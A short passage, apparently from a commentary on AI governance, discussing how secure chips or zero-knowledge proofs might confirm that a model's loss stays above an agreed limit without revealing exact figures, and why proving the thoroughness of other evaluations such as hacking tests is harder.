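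If companies agreed on a limit, they might not have to publish their figures. A secure chip or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm only that a model's loss was still above the limit, which would tell competitors much less than the exact value. OpenAI hesitated before publishing its own numbers because they show competitors where it stands. thezvi thinks Anthropic may be unable to release comparable figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. A yes or no might be easier to disclose, though lawyers would have to decide that.

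It would be much harder to prove anything useful about the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity. A secure chip or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that a low score on a hacking test is genuine, but no method described here could show that the company had tried hard enough to find out what the model can do.
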